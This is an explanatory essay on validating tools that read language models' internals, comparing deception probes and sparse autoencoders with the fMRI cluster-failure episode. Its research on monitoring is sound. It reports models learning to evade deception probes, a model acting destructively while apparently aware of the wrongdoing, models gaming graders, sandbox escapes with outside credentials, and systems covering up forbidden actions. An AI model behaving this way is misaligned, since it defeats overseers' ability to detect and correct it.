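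Other experiments also suggest that these probes respond to the instruction. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) reports that probes detected a deceptive prompt whether or not the model went on to deceive. The probes also failed after small changes of style, but training them on examples in four styles made them work on new styles. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports that probes trained on spontaneous deception detected instructed deception almost perfectly, while probes trained on instructed deception were worse at detecting spontaneous deception than probes trained on it.

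An auditor cares mostly about spontaneous lies. The detector in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) separated instructed lies from truthful answers almost perfectly, but at the researchers' threshold it flagged only 9% of spontaneous lies in a model with 8 billion weights and 2% in one with 70 billion. They note that the lies it missed were subtle. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) describes a similar gap in Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest responses from four models. On one of its seven datasets, built from hazardous questions, only a probe trained on the benchmark detected the lies.

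### Better results from broader training data

The best evidence that deception probes can work comes from *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI safety research organization FAR.AI. The researchers avoided the question of intent by looking for knowing falsehoods, meaning statements the model represents as false. They collected 163,016 transcripts, mostly ones in which the assistant contradicted something stated earlier in the conversation. Anyone could label these from the text, and a separate check suggested that about 0.7% of the labels were wrong.

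The researchers then tested whether probes trained on this material could detect lies that nobody can identify from the text. They used two model organisms that denied having the same hidden goal, though one of them did have it. With the reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.995 and flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials. Earlier researchers had found probes ineffective in this setting, so the training data and the probe's design evidently matter a lot. This probe is a small transformer that reads activations from six layers and many tokens, so it is much more complex than a weighted sum.

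They also tested probes on AI agents instructed to carry out a hidden task alongside the one the user requested. On the SHADE-Arena scenarios, their best probe scored 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest language model that read only the agent's actions. On the BashArena scenarios, the scores were 0.980 and 0.976.

The researchers got these results by inserting a question after each step, writing in both "Yes" and "No" as answers, and comparing the probe's scores for the two. On BashArena they had to ask specifically whether the agent had worked towards a hidden side task, because vaguer questions caused false alarms in long transcripts. An investigator who did not know what kind of misbehaviour to ask about might do worse. In both tests, researchers had planted the goals or written them into the instructions, so the results don't show how well the probes detect goals that arise in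 ordinary training.

### When deception is rare

When deception is rare, even a probe with excellent scores can produce mostly false alarms, as a medical test for a rare illness can. Suppose a probe catches 95% of deceptive responses and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, and that one response in 10,000 is deceptive. In a million responses, it would flag 95 of the 100 deceptive ones and about 10,000 of the 999,900 honest ones, so only about one flag in 106 would be correct.

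With FAR.AI's detection rate of 94% and false-alarm rate of 3%, about one alarm in 320 would be real. The researchers could choose a stricter threshold to reduce false alarms, but the probe would catch fewer lies. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500. Even if a test produced no false alarms, it would need more than 31,000 independent honest responses to bring the upper 95% bound on the false-alarm rate that low.

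Misuse probes have the same problem with false alarms. Anthropic's probe passes on about 55,000 of every million exchanges, most of them presumably harmless. This is workable because a second classifier checks those exchanges, and the system flags only about 500 per million overall. If a deception probe had a second check that was equally accurate and made unrelated mistakes, the 95 real alarms would fall to about 90 and the false ones to about 100. But two probes trained on the same activations may well share the same mistakes, and there is no accepted second test for deception to use instead.

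### One deception probe and the biomarker stages

The Apollo probe trained on pairs of instructions can go through the same stages as a biomarker in drug development.

The probe can pass this stage, which only requires someone to write down a use. The context of use might be "to flag responses in which Llama-3.3-70B is deliberately misleading a user, so that a person can review them". A narrower statement might be better, because probes built for specific types of deception often beat a general one in tests on artificial examples. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) built probes for 16 types, and the matching probe did better in 12 of the 16 cases.

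The probe fails at the next stage, analytical validation, because its results are not repeatable enough. They depend much more on the wording of the training prompts than on the random seed. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues attribute 70.6% of the variation in probe performance to the instructions used in training. Standard logistic regression has a single best solution, so the same examples give essentially the same weights whatever the seed. The seed matters somewhat for the larger Gemini probes, where picking the best of 100 seeds lowered the weighted error by 0.8 percentage points on average.

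The two Apollo probes, which had the same developers and purpose, show the same problem on a single model. When Gupta, Nutter and colleagues asked the model to answer as a medieval peasant, who would be sincerely wrong about many things, the probe trained on role-play flagged 96% of the responses and the one trained on instruction pairs flagged 4%.

Jayabahu found a still larger disagreement in a smaller Llama model. He fitted one probe on a reference prompt and another on a variant of it. Both were perfect on a validation set of truthful answers to allies, so that test could not distinguish them. On the same answers to rivals, one had an AUROC of 0.986 and the other 0.080. The probe that scored 0.080 may have learned to detect the answer the task called for, which is truthful for allies and false for rivals.

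Developers also can't assume that a deception probe will still work after they update a model. Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues found that the average AUROC of deception probes outside their training domain fell to 0.376 after reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for good results, even though this training never targeted the probes. The average covers four models, and the results varied widely.

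The later stages are also incomplete. The probe's output correlates strongly with deception in Apollo's test scenarios, but similar probes perform poorly on spontaneous lies. To measure the effect of acting on that output, researchers would have to compare audits with and without the probe, counting the deceptive models caught and the honest models wrongly rejected in each. The closest experiment so far is AuditBench. According to Hollinsworth and colleagues, tools that read a model's internals did not improve the auditing agent's performance in that experiment.

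### Training against a probe

If a probe detects deception, a developer might want to penalize the model whenever the probe's score is high. The model could avoid the penalty equally well by becoming more honest or by continuing to deceive while its activations change so that the probe no longer detects the deception.

Suppose a model has only two activations, and deception raises both. A probe with weights (1, 0) reads only the first. Training that penalizes the probe's score can reduce the first activation and leave the second, so the score falls while the behaviour stays the same. The score would then be as poor a guide to deception as premature heartbeats were to the risk of death in patients on the drugs that suppressed them. A new probe with weights (0, 1) would still detect the deception, but the developer would need new examples that she already knew were deceptive to train it.

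There is some evidence that this happens. Rohan Gupta and Erik Jenner (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models to evade probes. According to Jayabahu's summary, monitors that scored individual tokens became highly vulnerable, while probes that took the highest score or learned which tokens to attend to remained robust. Taufeeque and colleagues' result also shows that a probe can stop working even when the model isn't being trained against it, so a falling score during training does not by itself prove that a model is learning to hide something.

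A low score also doesn't prove that the information is gone. Jayabahu used rewards to train a model until it lied to rivals every time. A probe fitted on the model's truthful answers to allies scored 0.006 at recovering a secret bit from its activations with rivals. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations. This is encouraging for repairing failed probes, but the model's instructions stated the secret bit, so the new probe may only have detected a copy of it. The new probe also needed labelled examples of the model lying, which a developer may not have.

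The lie detector in the preference-learning experiments read the activations of the original model, not those of the model in training. This is a partial safeguard because the model in training can't lower its score just by rearranging its own activations, though it could still learn to write lies that the detector misses. The researchers repeated the measurement with a probe trained on the trained model's activations and concluded that their estimates of undetected deception did not depend on which model they had read.

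People can also try to evade a probe, and Kramár and colleagues say their methods do little to stop attackers who adapt. A developer who trains against a probe should therefore judge the result using evidence that was not used in training, such as confirmed cases of deception, or at least a second probe.

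## Brain-imaging software with an unmeasured error rate

For most of the first 25 years of functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), neuroscientists did not know how often their software mistakenly identified parts of the brain as active. By contrast, researchers who publish a deception probe usually report how often it raises false alarms.

### How a scan becomes a map of active regions

An fMRI scanner tracks the oxygen in the blood, which changes where the brain is working harder. It records the brain as a grid of small boxes called voxels, often about three millimetres wide. A typical analysis goes like this:

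1. Volunteers alternate between a task and rest while the scanner records the whole brain every few seconds.
2. Software lines up the images, fits each brain to a common template and blurs the images slightly by averaging neighbouring voxels.
3. In each voxel, the software tests whether the signal follows the task across a group of people, or follows it more closely in one group than in another.
4. It keeps the voxels whose p-value (the chance of so strong a result if nothing is going on) is below a cutoff, such as 0.01 or 0.001.
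5. It joins neighbouring survivors into clusters and reports a cluster as active if it is bigger than chance would normally produce.

*Deficient approaches to human neuroimaging* gives a figure of roughly 50,000 voxels per brain, each of which is tested separately. With a cutoff of 0.001, about 50 of them would pass by chance. Researchers therefore try to limit the familywise error rate, the chance of even one false finding anywhere in the brain, to 5%. They could require a p-value of one in a million at every voxel, but that is stricter than necessary because the signals in neighbouring voxels tend to rise and fall together. The cluster rule in step 5 is popular because a weak response spread over a region can pass it even when no single voxel would pass on its own.

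### The dead salmon

Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what those people were feeling. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, they reported analysing the scan with standard software, using a significance cutoff of 0.001 and a minimum of three neighbouring voxels. Sixteen of 8,064 voxels were "active", including a cluster inside the brain cavity. No active voxels remained after either of two standard corrections for multiple tests, even when they raised the permitted error rate from 5% to 25%.

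In a later paper of the same title, Bennett and colleagues counted how often researchers skipped such corrections. About a quarter of the fMRI studies published in the journal *NeuroImage* in 2008 used none, and at one conference poster session only 9 of 42 researchers had used one. Every major software package already included corrections, so Bennett and colleagues suspected that researchers avoided them for fear of losing their results.

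The salmon was good evidence against uncorrected analyses but much weaker evidence for the corrections, because a correction that fails half the time would still pass a test on one fish half the time. One correction that Bennett and colleagues recommended uses Gaussian random field theory to estimate what smooth random noise looks like. They used it to test individual voxels for activity, but researchers could also use it to test clusters of voxels, and the cluster version turned out to be unreliable.

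### Three million analyses of people at rest

In *Cluster failure* (2016), Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson tested the corrections on real scans of 499 healthy people in Beijing, Cambridge and Oulu who had rested in the scanner without doing a task. They made up timetables for imaginary tasks, such as 30 seconds on and 30 seconds off, and ran the analysis as if the volunteers had followed them. They drew 20 or 40 people at random and tested whether the group responded to the task, or whether two randomly chosen halves responded differently. The right answer was always no, so any region the analysis flagged was a false positive.

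They did this 1,000 times for each combination of three sites, four timetables, four amounts of blurring, two group sizes, two questions, three ways of declaring activity and five functions from the three main packages (SPM, FSL and AFNI). That makes 2,880,000 analyses. If a function had the promised 5% error rate, about 50 of each 1,000 analyses should have detected activity, and the count would rarely fall outside the range from 37 to 63 by chance.

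For comparison, they also ran a permutation test. To compare two groups, this test reshuffles who belongs to which group thousands of times and records the largest cluster each time. It then reports a cluster from the real grouping only if that cluster is larger than 95% of the recorded ones. Because the test uses the scans themselves to estimate what chance can produce, it needs no theory of what the noise looks like.

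The table summarizes the results. The fourth row comes from an earlier version of the study, Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2015), *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?*, which used fewer scans.

| Rule for declaring activity | Chance of at least one false finding (target 5%) |
|---|---|
| Individual voxels, corrected | About 5%, often less |
| Clusters, cutoff 0.001 | Usually above 5%, sometimes close to it |
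| Clusters, cutoff 0.01 | Often 50% or more, and up to 70% |
| Cutoff 0.001 and at least 10 neighbouring voxels, no formal correction | 50–90% in all but one function |
| Permutation test, comparing two groups | About 5% |

Eklund and colleagues also reanalysed scans of people doing real tasks. In one experiment on words and objects, FSL's standard method gave a cluster a p-value of 0.018, low enough that a researcher would normally publish the result. The permutation test gave the same cluster a p-value of 0.249.

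### The wrong assumptions and the bug

SPM and FSL use a formula to decide how large a chance cluster can be, and it makes two assumptions about noise. The first is that the similarity between voxels falls off with distance along a bell-shaped curve. In real scans it falls off more slowly, so chance produces large clusters more often than the formula predicts. This matters most with the 0.01 cutoff, which lets more voxels through and so creates larger clusters. The second assumption is that the noise is equally smooth everywhere in the brain, but some regions are smoother than others, and false clusters appeared most often in the smoother ones.

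AFNI instead simulates noise, blurs it and counts how often clusters of each size appear. Its program made the same two assumptions and contained a bug. The blurring weakened the noise near the edges of the simulated volume, so the program underestimated how often chance produces a cluster of a given size. The bug was 15 years old when Eklund and colleagues found it during their tests. AFNI's developers fixed it in May 2015, and in one example the repaired program required clusters to be 15% larger.

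AFNI (2017) objected in a set of slides that the bug was not that important and that "up to 70%" summarized the results poorly. The first point is fair, since a bug in AFNI can't explain why SPM and FSL failed too. The second is fair about the average result, but a researcher using one of these packages could not know how close her own settings were to the worst case.

### How many papers the problem affected

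Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson wrote in their 2016 paper that its results questioned the validity of "some 40,000 fMRI studies", roughly the whole literature. Newspapers repeated the number, and Nichols wrote on his group's blog that he regretted the claim. The journal at first declined to correct the sentence because the error was one of interpretation, but it published their correction in August 2016. The new sentence referred to "a number of" studies and to weakly significant results.

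NISOx's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), from the same blog, gives Nichols's own rough estimate. He began with 40,000 papers and multiplied by the share that contained original data (80%), the share of those that corrected for multiple tests (59%), the share of those that used clusters (79%) and the share of those with a cutoff of 0.01 or looser (24%):

40,000 × 0.80 × 0.59 × 0.79 × 0.24 ≈ 3,600.

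About 13,000 other papers with original data had used no correction, so the problem the salmon illustrated was probably much more common than the one with clusters. *Cluster failure revisited* (Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols, 2018) later estimated that about 2,500 of 23,000 studies had used the worst cluster setting.

Discover's *False-Positive fMRI Hits The Mainstream* (2016) pointed out that the 70% figure is the chance of at least one false positive, not the share of findings in those papers that are false. A study that reports ten real active regions and one spurious one is mostly right. Eklund and colleagues advise readers to be most sceptical of papers with no correction and of clusters that barely reach significance. Large clusters with very small p-values might survive a better analysis, but usually nobody can check because few researchers archived their data.

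### The defence of stricter cutoffs

Guillaume Flandin and Karl Friston, who develop SPM, replied that the failure was already well known. In *Analysis of family-wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping* (Flandin and Friston, 2017), they argue that the cluster formula is an approximation that fails "when, and only when" researchers use a loose cutoff. This is a good defence of SPM's default, which was 0.001, but FSL's default was 0.01. In the sample behind Nichols's estimate, 53 of 68 FSL studies used a cutoff of 0.01 or looser, compared with 28 of 298 SPM studies. A paper's risk of false positives therefore depended heavily on which package the laboratory used, and most users were probably unaware of this. Even at 0.001, Eklund and colleagues usually found error rates above 5%.

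Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues (2017), in *Commentary: Cluster failure*, added that the results depend heavily on the voxel size to which the software resamples the scans. Eklund and colleagues had left this size at the default.

Other critics doubted that resting scans could serve as null data, because a resting brain is still active and its activity has structure. Nichols, Eklund and Knutsson (2017), in *A defense of using resting state fMRI as null data*, replied that the same background activity continues while people do tasks, so software has to cope with it anyway. They had also randomly split a uniform group of people scanned during a real task, compared the halves, and found the same false-positive rates. This is their strongest reply, because a random split leaves no real difference between the groups, whatever the brains are doing. In 2018 they tried more realistic task timings,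 including ones that differed from person to person, and the error rates did not fall.

By then all three packages offered permutation tests, and AFNI had added a noise model with the slower fall-off. Nichols also urged journals to require researchers to share their complete statistical maps, so that others could recheck a result without rescanning anyone.

### Why the failure lasted

By about 2000, researchers who compare brain anatomy had already been advised not to use the cluster rule, because smoothness varies across the brain. In 2012 Eklund and others tested SPM on nearly 1,500 resting scans, analysing each person separately. For one timetable and a light blur, *Increasing the reliability of data analysis of functional magnetic resonance imaging* gives a false-positive rate of 44%, against a target of 5%. These results attracted little attention until the 2016 paper reported an alarming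 number in a prominent journal.

The packages were also easy to trust. Laboratories shared them, analyses took little effort to run, and researchers could produce a coloured map of the brain without understanding random field theory. The maps looked reasonable even when they were wrong. False clusters were most common in the posterior cingulate, a region in a well-known brain network, so a neuroscientist could easily have thought of an explanation for one.

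Scanning is expensive, so developers had mostly validated their methods on simulated noise. A method that assumes a bell-shaped fall-off will pass if the simulated noise has one too, even if real noise does not. Eklund and colleagues could test at such a scale only because laboratories had begun to pool their scans in public collections.

Researchers also had little reason to look for a stricter tool than AFNI's program, which contained the bug and was also the most lenient. According to a post on Stanford's reproducibility site, a growing number of papers had used FSL or SPM for most of the analysis and then switched to AFNI's program for the correction.

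### Running the whole pipeline on empty data

The case suggests that before a method becomes routine, its developers should run the entire pipeline, with the settings people use in practice, on many real datasets known to contain no effect and count how often it finds one. Interpretability researchers can run a similar test on neural networks with randomized weights.

Testing each step separately would not have been enough to find the errors. When Eklund and colleagues checked the statistics for individual voxels, the values from most functions matched the theory well. The errors appeared only at the last step, when the software grouped those values into clusters, and the size of the errors depended on earlier choices about blurring and cutoffs. Developers have begun to run Eklund's test on new methods. *LISA improves statistical analysis for fMRI* introduced one and reported that it passed,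 with false-positive rates within 5%.

It takes care to find data that contain no effect. The permutation test worked well for comparing two groups, but it sometimes produced too many false positives when used to check whether a single group responded to the task, especially with the Oulu scans. Eklund and colleagues traced many of these to a large vein at the top of the head, whose signal happened to follow some of the made-up task timetables in many people at once. After they trained a program to remove such artifacts from the Oulu scans, the test's error rate fell to about 5%. FSL's standard formula still produced too many false positives after the same cleaning.

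Empty data can also make a method look more reliable than it is if they are too unlike real data. One FSL function, FLAME1, had very low error rates on resting scans. It allows for differences in how strongly people respond to a task, and people at rest do not differ in this way, so the function was too conservative. On randomly split scans from a real task, where people did differ, its error rate was as high as that of FSL's ordinary method.

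A method that never reports an effect would also pass a test on data with no real effects. Voxel-by-voxel correction kept false positives at or below 5% throughout the 2016 study, but researchers seldom use it because it misses too many real effects. Developers therefore also need positive controls to measure how many real effects their method misses at the settings that passed the test.

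## Tools that read a model's internal states in safety reports

Neuroscientists had used their cluster corrections for years before anyone tested them on thousands of groups of resting scans. AI developers have begun to rely on interpretability tools much sooner. Anthropic's system cards, which report each new model's abilities and risks, now include readings of the model's internal states from tools such as sparse autoencoders and language models that describe activations in words. The cards use some of these readings to support claims such as that a model knew it was doing something wrong.

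### How a sparse autoencoder works

Each neuron in a language model produces one number for each token. Researchers once hoped that each neuron would stand for one concept, but many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a combination of neurons represents each concept. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives an example in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". A hundred neurons can form 4,950 such pairs.

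A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to find these combinations. Let *x* be the activation at one layer, a list of numbers. The autoencoder turns it into a much longer list of feature values,

*f* = ReLU(*W*ₑ*x* + *b*ₑ),

where ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. It then tries to rebuild the activation from the features:

*x̂* = *W*_d *f* + *b*_d.

Training adjusts the weights *W* and constants *b* to make this loss small, on average, over a very large number of activations:

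*L* = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* Σ *f*ᵢ.

The squared error penalizes a poor reconstruction, and the sum penalizes the use of many features. Researchers fix the length of each column of *W*_d, because otherwise training could lower the sum by shrinking the features and enlarging the weights. Some versions drop the sum and keep only a fixed number of the largest features.

If *λ* is 0.1, a description whose feature values add up to 4, with a squared error of 0.5, has a loss of 0.9. A fuller description whose values add up to 10, with an error of 0.1, has a loss of 1.1, so training favours the shorter one. If *λ* is 0.05, the losses are 0.7 and 0.6, and training favours the fuller one. The researcher's settings therefore affect which features exist. This may partly explain why, as Astral Codex Ten recounts, teams that mapped the same model got different results.

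The loss does not reward features for making sense to people. Researchers label each feature afterwards, usually by reading the passages where it is most active or having a language model read them. A label that fits those passages may not fit the others where the feature is active. Astral Codex Ten describes a feature that researchers took to mean "God", but such a feature might also be active on any awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection to religion.

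To explain an action, researchers also need to know which active features influenced it. They can estimate this with gradient attribution, which multiplies a feature's value by the sensitivity of the output to that feature. If the value is 4 and the output rises by 0.5 for each unit, removing the feature should lower the output by about 2. The estimate assumes that the sensitivity stays constant as the feature's value falls to zero, which is often untrue.

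According to Astral Codex Ten, attempts to use sparse autoencoders for practical tasks such as lie detection generally did no better than simpler methods. In Anthropic's June 2026 *Circuits Updates*, researchers call them "a valuable tool", though the company asks readers to treat these notes like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. The two views are compatible because a simpler method such as a linear probe needs labelled examples of the thing it detects, whereas an investigator can look through a sparse autoencoder's active features without knowing in advance what she will find.

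### Tools that describe activations in words

An activation-to-text tool gives the investigator sentences instead of a list of features. Anthropic announced one kind, the activation oracle, on 19 December 2025 on the Transformer Circuits Thread, its site for interpretability research. Developers insert an activation into the oracle's input as if it were a word, and the oracle answers questions about it. To train the oracle, they need questions with known answers, such as what the text that produced the activation was about.

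A natural language autoencoder (NLA) does not need such answers. It has the same overall design as a sparse autoencoder, but a paragraph of text takes the place of the list of features:

1. One language model, the activation verbalizer, receives an activation *h* and writes a description *z*.
2. A second language model, the reconstructor, reads only *z* and produces its best estimate *ĥ* of the activation.
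3. Training rewards both models when ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² is small. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, because its output is a choice of words and ordinary gradients cannot pass through it.

If the reconstructor can rebuild the activation, the description must contain information about it. But the reward depends on how good the reconstruction is, not on whether the description is true. Suppose a model is processing a request to book a hotel in Lisbon, and the verbalizer writes that an impatient customer wants a hotel in Lisbon. The words "hotel" and "Lisbon" may be enough for a good reconstruction, so the invented "impatient" would barely lower the reward. Anthropic warns that NLAs confabulate, as one would expect from this design.

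Investigators can check some invented details against the text. For example, a description that says the customer mentioned Lisbon is wrong if the customer never did. They can't check a statement about an unspoken doubt this way, though that is the kind of statement they most want from the tool. A partial test would be to delete the phrase and run the reconstructor again. If the reconstruction error stays the same, the phrase carried no information about the activation. If the error rises, the phrase carried some, though it could still mislead a human reader.

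### What Anthropic has used the tools to claim

In February 2026 Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that it had "experimented with" tools that read a model's internal states. In the cards that followed, including those for Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, it used them to support statements about whether a model recognized wrongdoing or recognized that it was being tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview is dated 7 April, less than four months after the company announced activation oracles.

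*White-Box Interpretability*, a guide to the Mythos Preview card, describes a sparse autoencoder trained on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. Anthropic used gradient attribution to identify the important features, whose labels include "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". The activations came from a snapshot of the model during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. If training continued after the snapshot, researchers would have to check that the features still fitted the released model, since deception probes can stop working after further training.

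Anthropic also looked in Mythos Preview's activations for signs that the model recognized a test without writing so. According to Yalvaçer, in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, Anthropic then suppressed those representations to see whether the model's behaviour changed. This is better evidence than a feature's label alone, because a feature can be active whenever a model reads about tests without affecting what the model does, and only an intervention can rule that out.

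In June, Anthropic wrote in the card for Mythos 5 that the model sometimes acts recklessly or destructively to achieve a user's goals. It added that interpretability analyses indicate the model "is aware that these actions are transgressive". A feature with a label like "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" could be active because the model represents its own action as wrong, or because the commands resemble those in stories about hacking. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving the model the same destructive command with the owner's clear permission. If the feature is just as active, it is responding to the command and not to the transgression.

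According to Digital Applied (2026), a vendor that summarized the Mythos 5 card, the model showed hidden awareness of being graded in about 24% of training episodes in coding environments where it had many chances to game the grader. The summary describes 6% as actively exploitative. The model almost never wrote about the grading. The awareness affected how it presented its work, for instance with more hedging, but not the code itself.

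A rate like this mixes correct detections with false alarms. If a tool catches a share *s* of real cases and wrongly flags a share *a* of the others, and it flags a share *r* overall, the true share is

*p* = (*r* − *a*)/(*s* − *a*).

Suppose the tool catches 80% of the cases in which the model is thinking about being graded, and flags 24% of all cases. The true share is 20% if the false-alarm rate is 10%, but under 7% if the false-alarm rate is 20%. False alarms are a particular worry in coding environments, because the text is full of tests and scores whether or not the model is thinking about being graded. To estimate the false-alarm rate, researchers would need similar coding sessions with plenty of tests in the text but no sign that anyone is scoring the model.

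Unspoken awareness of being tested matters more as models get better at recognizing tests. In November Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, which share one underlying model, though Fable has stricter safeguards. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic ran its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain them. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 also voiced suspicion of a test more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic concedes that this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict.

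Researchers would need a validated detector of unspoken suspicion to compare the escape rate in runs where the model suspected a test with the rate in runs where it did not. Otherwise, they can sort the runs only by what the model wrote. Anthropic lists interpretability as a source of evidence about the new models, along with monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and external testing.

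On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, as Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of them, the interpretability company Goodfire, will place researchers at OpenAI to analyse its models' internals, including their activations, mainly to monitor training runs. Another, Apollo Research, will assess whether monitoring could detect the reasoning behind an attempt to subvert safeguards. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that they get less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September.

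### Why Anthropic moved quickly

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to understand neural networks fully, by breaking them into components and describing how they interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains why the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

One reason is that written reasoning may become a poorer guide to what a model is doing. Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. Lindsey adds that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's. If more of a model's reasoning happens only in its activations, someone who reads transcripts will miss more of it.

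The other main reason is that AI systems have already misbehaved in ways that need explaining. Claude and other systems have attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey writes that investigations of these events often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, which is a natural question for interpretability.

These are good reasons to want the tools, but they are not evidence that the tools work. They also make validation harder. An investigator can most easily check a tool's description of a model's doubts when the model goes on to write about them, but that is when she needs the tool least. As models write less of their reasoning, she will depend more on the activations and have less to compare them with. Lindsey does list evaluating these monitoring techniques among the tasks that have become more urgent. The FDA's accelerated approval similarly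 accepts weaker evidence when the need is urgent, but the agency then requires further trials.

### Networks that have learned nothing

For an interpretability tool, the nearest equivalent of Eklund's resting scans is a network with random weights. It has the same architecture as a trained model but has learned nothing, so any explanation the tool gives of how it understands language must be wrong.

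In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), Méloux and colleagues write that probes, sparse autoencoders, methods that score the importance of each input and even some causal analyses can all produce plausible explanations of random networks. They recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against explicit alternatives.

A sparse autoencoder can find features with sensible labels even in a random network. Every time the word "Paris" appears, it adds roughly the same pattern to the network's activations, so the autoencoder can learn a feature that is active on "Paris". The feature is real, but it reflects the text rather than anything the network has learned. A researcher who finds a "Paris" feature in a trained model therefore has to show that it does more than its counterpart in a random one, for example that it responds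 to a description of the Eiffel Tower that never names the city.

Random networks are a weak baseline for testing claims about hidden awareness. They can't write coherent text or recognize a test, so a tool could easily find more "awareness" in a trained model and still be wrong about when that awareness occurs. A stronger baseline would be the same trained model in situations where it has nothing to hide. For a verbalizer, researchers could also swap in activations from an unrelated conversation and count how often the description still mentions doubt or concealment.

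### A positive control that scored below the null

*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes six measurements that went wrong during research on how language models refuse harmful requests. Each produced a plausible number instead of an error message. In the clearest case, a researcher could have concluded that something was absent when the instrument could not have detected it.

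The question was whether a model's decision to refuse draws on its representation of moral content. Researchers can represent a concept as a direction in activation space by subtracting the average activation on one kind of text from the average on another. Reblitz-Richardson built a three-dimensional moral subspace from several such directions. The test measures how much of another direction lies inside that subspace, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). A low score for the refusal direction would not necessarily mean that refusal has little to do with morality.

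Reblitz-Richardson took the measurement in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct at the token that marks the end of the user's prompt, where the model's decision to refuse can be read. To stand out from chance, a direction had to score above 0.557, the 95th percentile for random directions drawn to have the same overall spread as real activations. The positive controls, which were directions already known to be moral, scored only between 0.40 and 0.47.

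The cause was the shape of the activations at that token. Their effective number of dimensions can be estimated with the participation ratio,

PR = (Σ*λ*ᵢ)² / Σ*λ*ᵢ²,

where each *λ*ᵢ is the amount of variation along one independent direction. Four directions with equal variation give 16/4, or 4. If one of the four varies seven times as much as each of the others, the ratio is 100/52, or about 1.9. OLMo's activations have thousands of dimensions, but at this token the participation ratio was only 14.7. On the words of the request itself, it was above 40.

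For a three-dimensional subspace, a random direction in *n* dimensions typically scores about √(3/*n*). With 40 dimensions that is 0.27, which leaves plenty of room for a moral direction to score higher. With 14.7 dimensions it is 0.45, in the middle of the range that the known moral directions reached, so they were indistinguishable from random ones. A score of 0.2 for the refusal direction would therefore have proved nothing, just as a plasmid gel proves nothing when its control lane is blank.

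The test can still work when the participation ratio is low. In another model, GPT-OSS-20B, the positive controls stayed above the null even though the ratio at the corresponding token was only about 13. A low ratio can be a sign of trouble, but a researcher still has to run the control to find out whether the test works.

Reblitz-Richardson then compared the refusal direction directly with the direction for moral judgement. Their similarity in OLMo was 0.10, while the 95th percentile for random pairs was 0.41. Reblitz-Richardson interprets this as real separation. The comparison would be more convincing with its own positive control, showing that two related directions can score above 0.41 at that token.

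### Five other failures and a random-steering control

Reblitz-Richardson's other failures came from the choice of null, the arithmetic or the conditions of the experiment:

1. In Llama-3.1, one of the numbers in the activation accounted for 32% of all the variation and seemed likely to distort every measurement. It did so on the words of the request, but the activations at the end-of-prompt token, where the decision was measured, were unaffected.
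2. In Qwen2.5, a single number accounted for 59% of the variation. Random directions drawn to match the activations then nearly all pointed the same way, and the 95th percentile for the similarity of two of them was 0.995. Almost no real result could exceed such a null. Rescaling every number to the same spread is the main remedy, but in one test two reasonable remedies gave opposite answers.
3. An analysis divided the refusal signal in OLMo among the model's components. The parts should have added up to the whole, but they came to 3.05 times as much, because the calculation skipped a rescaling step that OLMo applies after each block. The quality check required only that the total be at least 0.90, so the analysis passed. With the missing step included, the total was 0.9999.
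4. Reasoning text inserted into GPT-OSS-20B could make it refuse harmless requests, but in seven attempts it never made the model comply with a harmful one. Deliberation seemed to work in only one direction. However, the model already refused those harmful requests very firmly, and no successes in seven attempts is compatible with a true rate of about a third. When stronger text was used, the model complied with six requests out of ten.
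5. At layer 16, Llama seemed to have a one-way commitment to refusing that OLMo lacked, with a gap of 1.03 on the measure used. Llama had already made its decision by that layer. When Reblitz-Richardson compared the models at layer 12, before either had decided, the gap shrank to 0.26.

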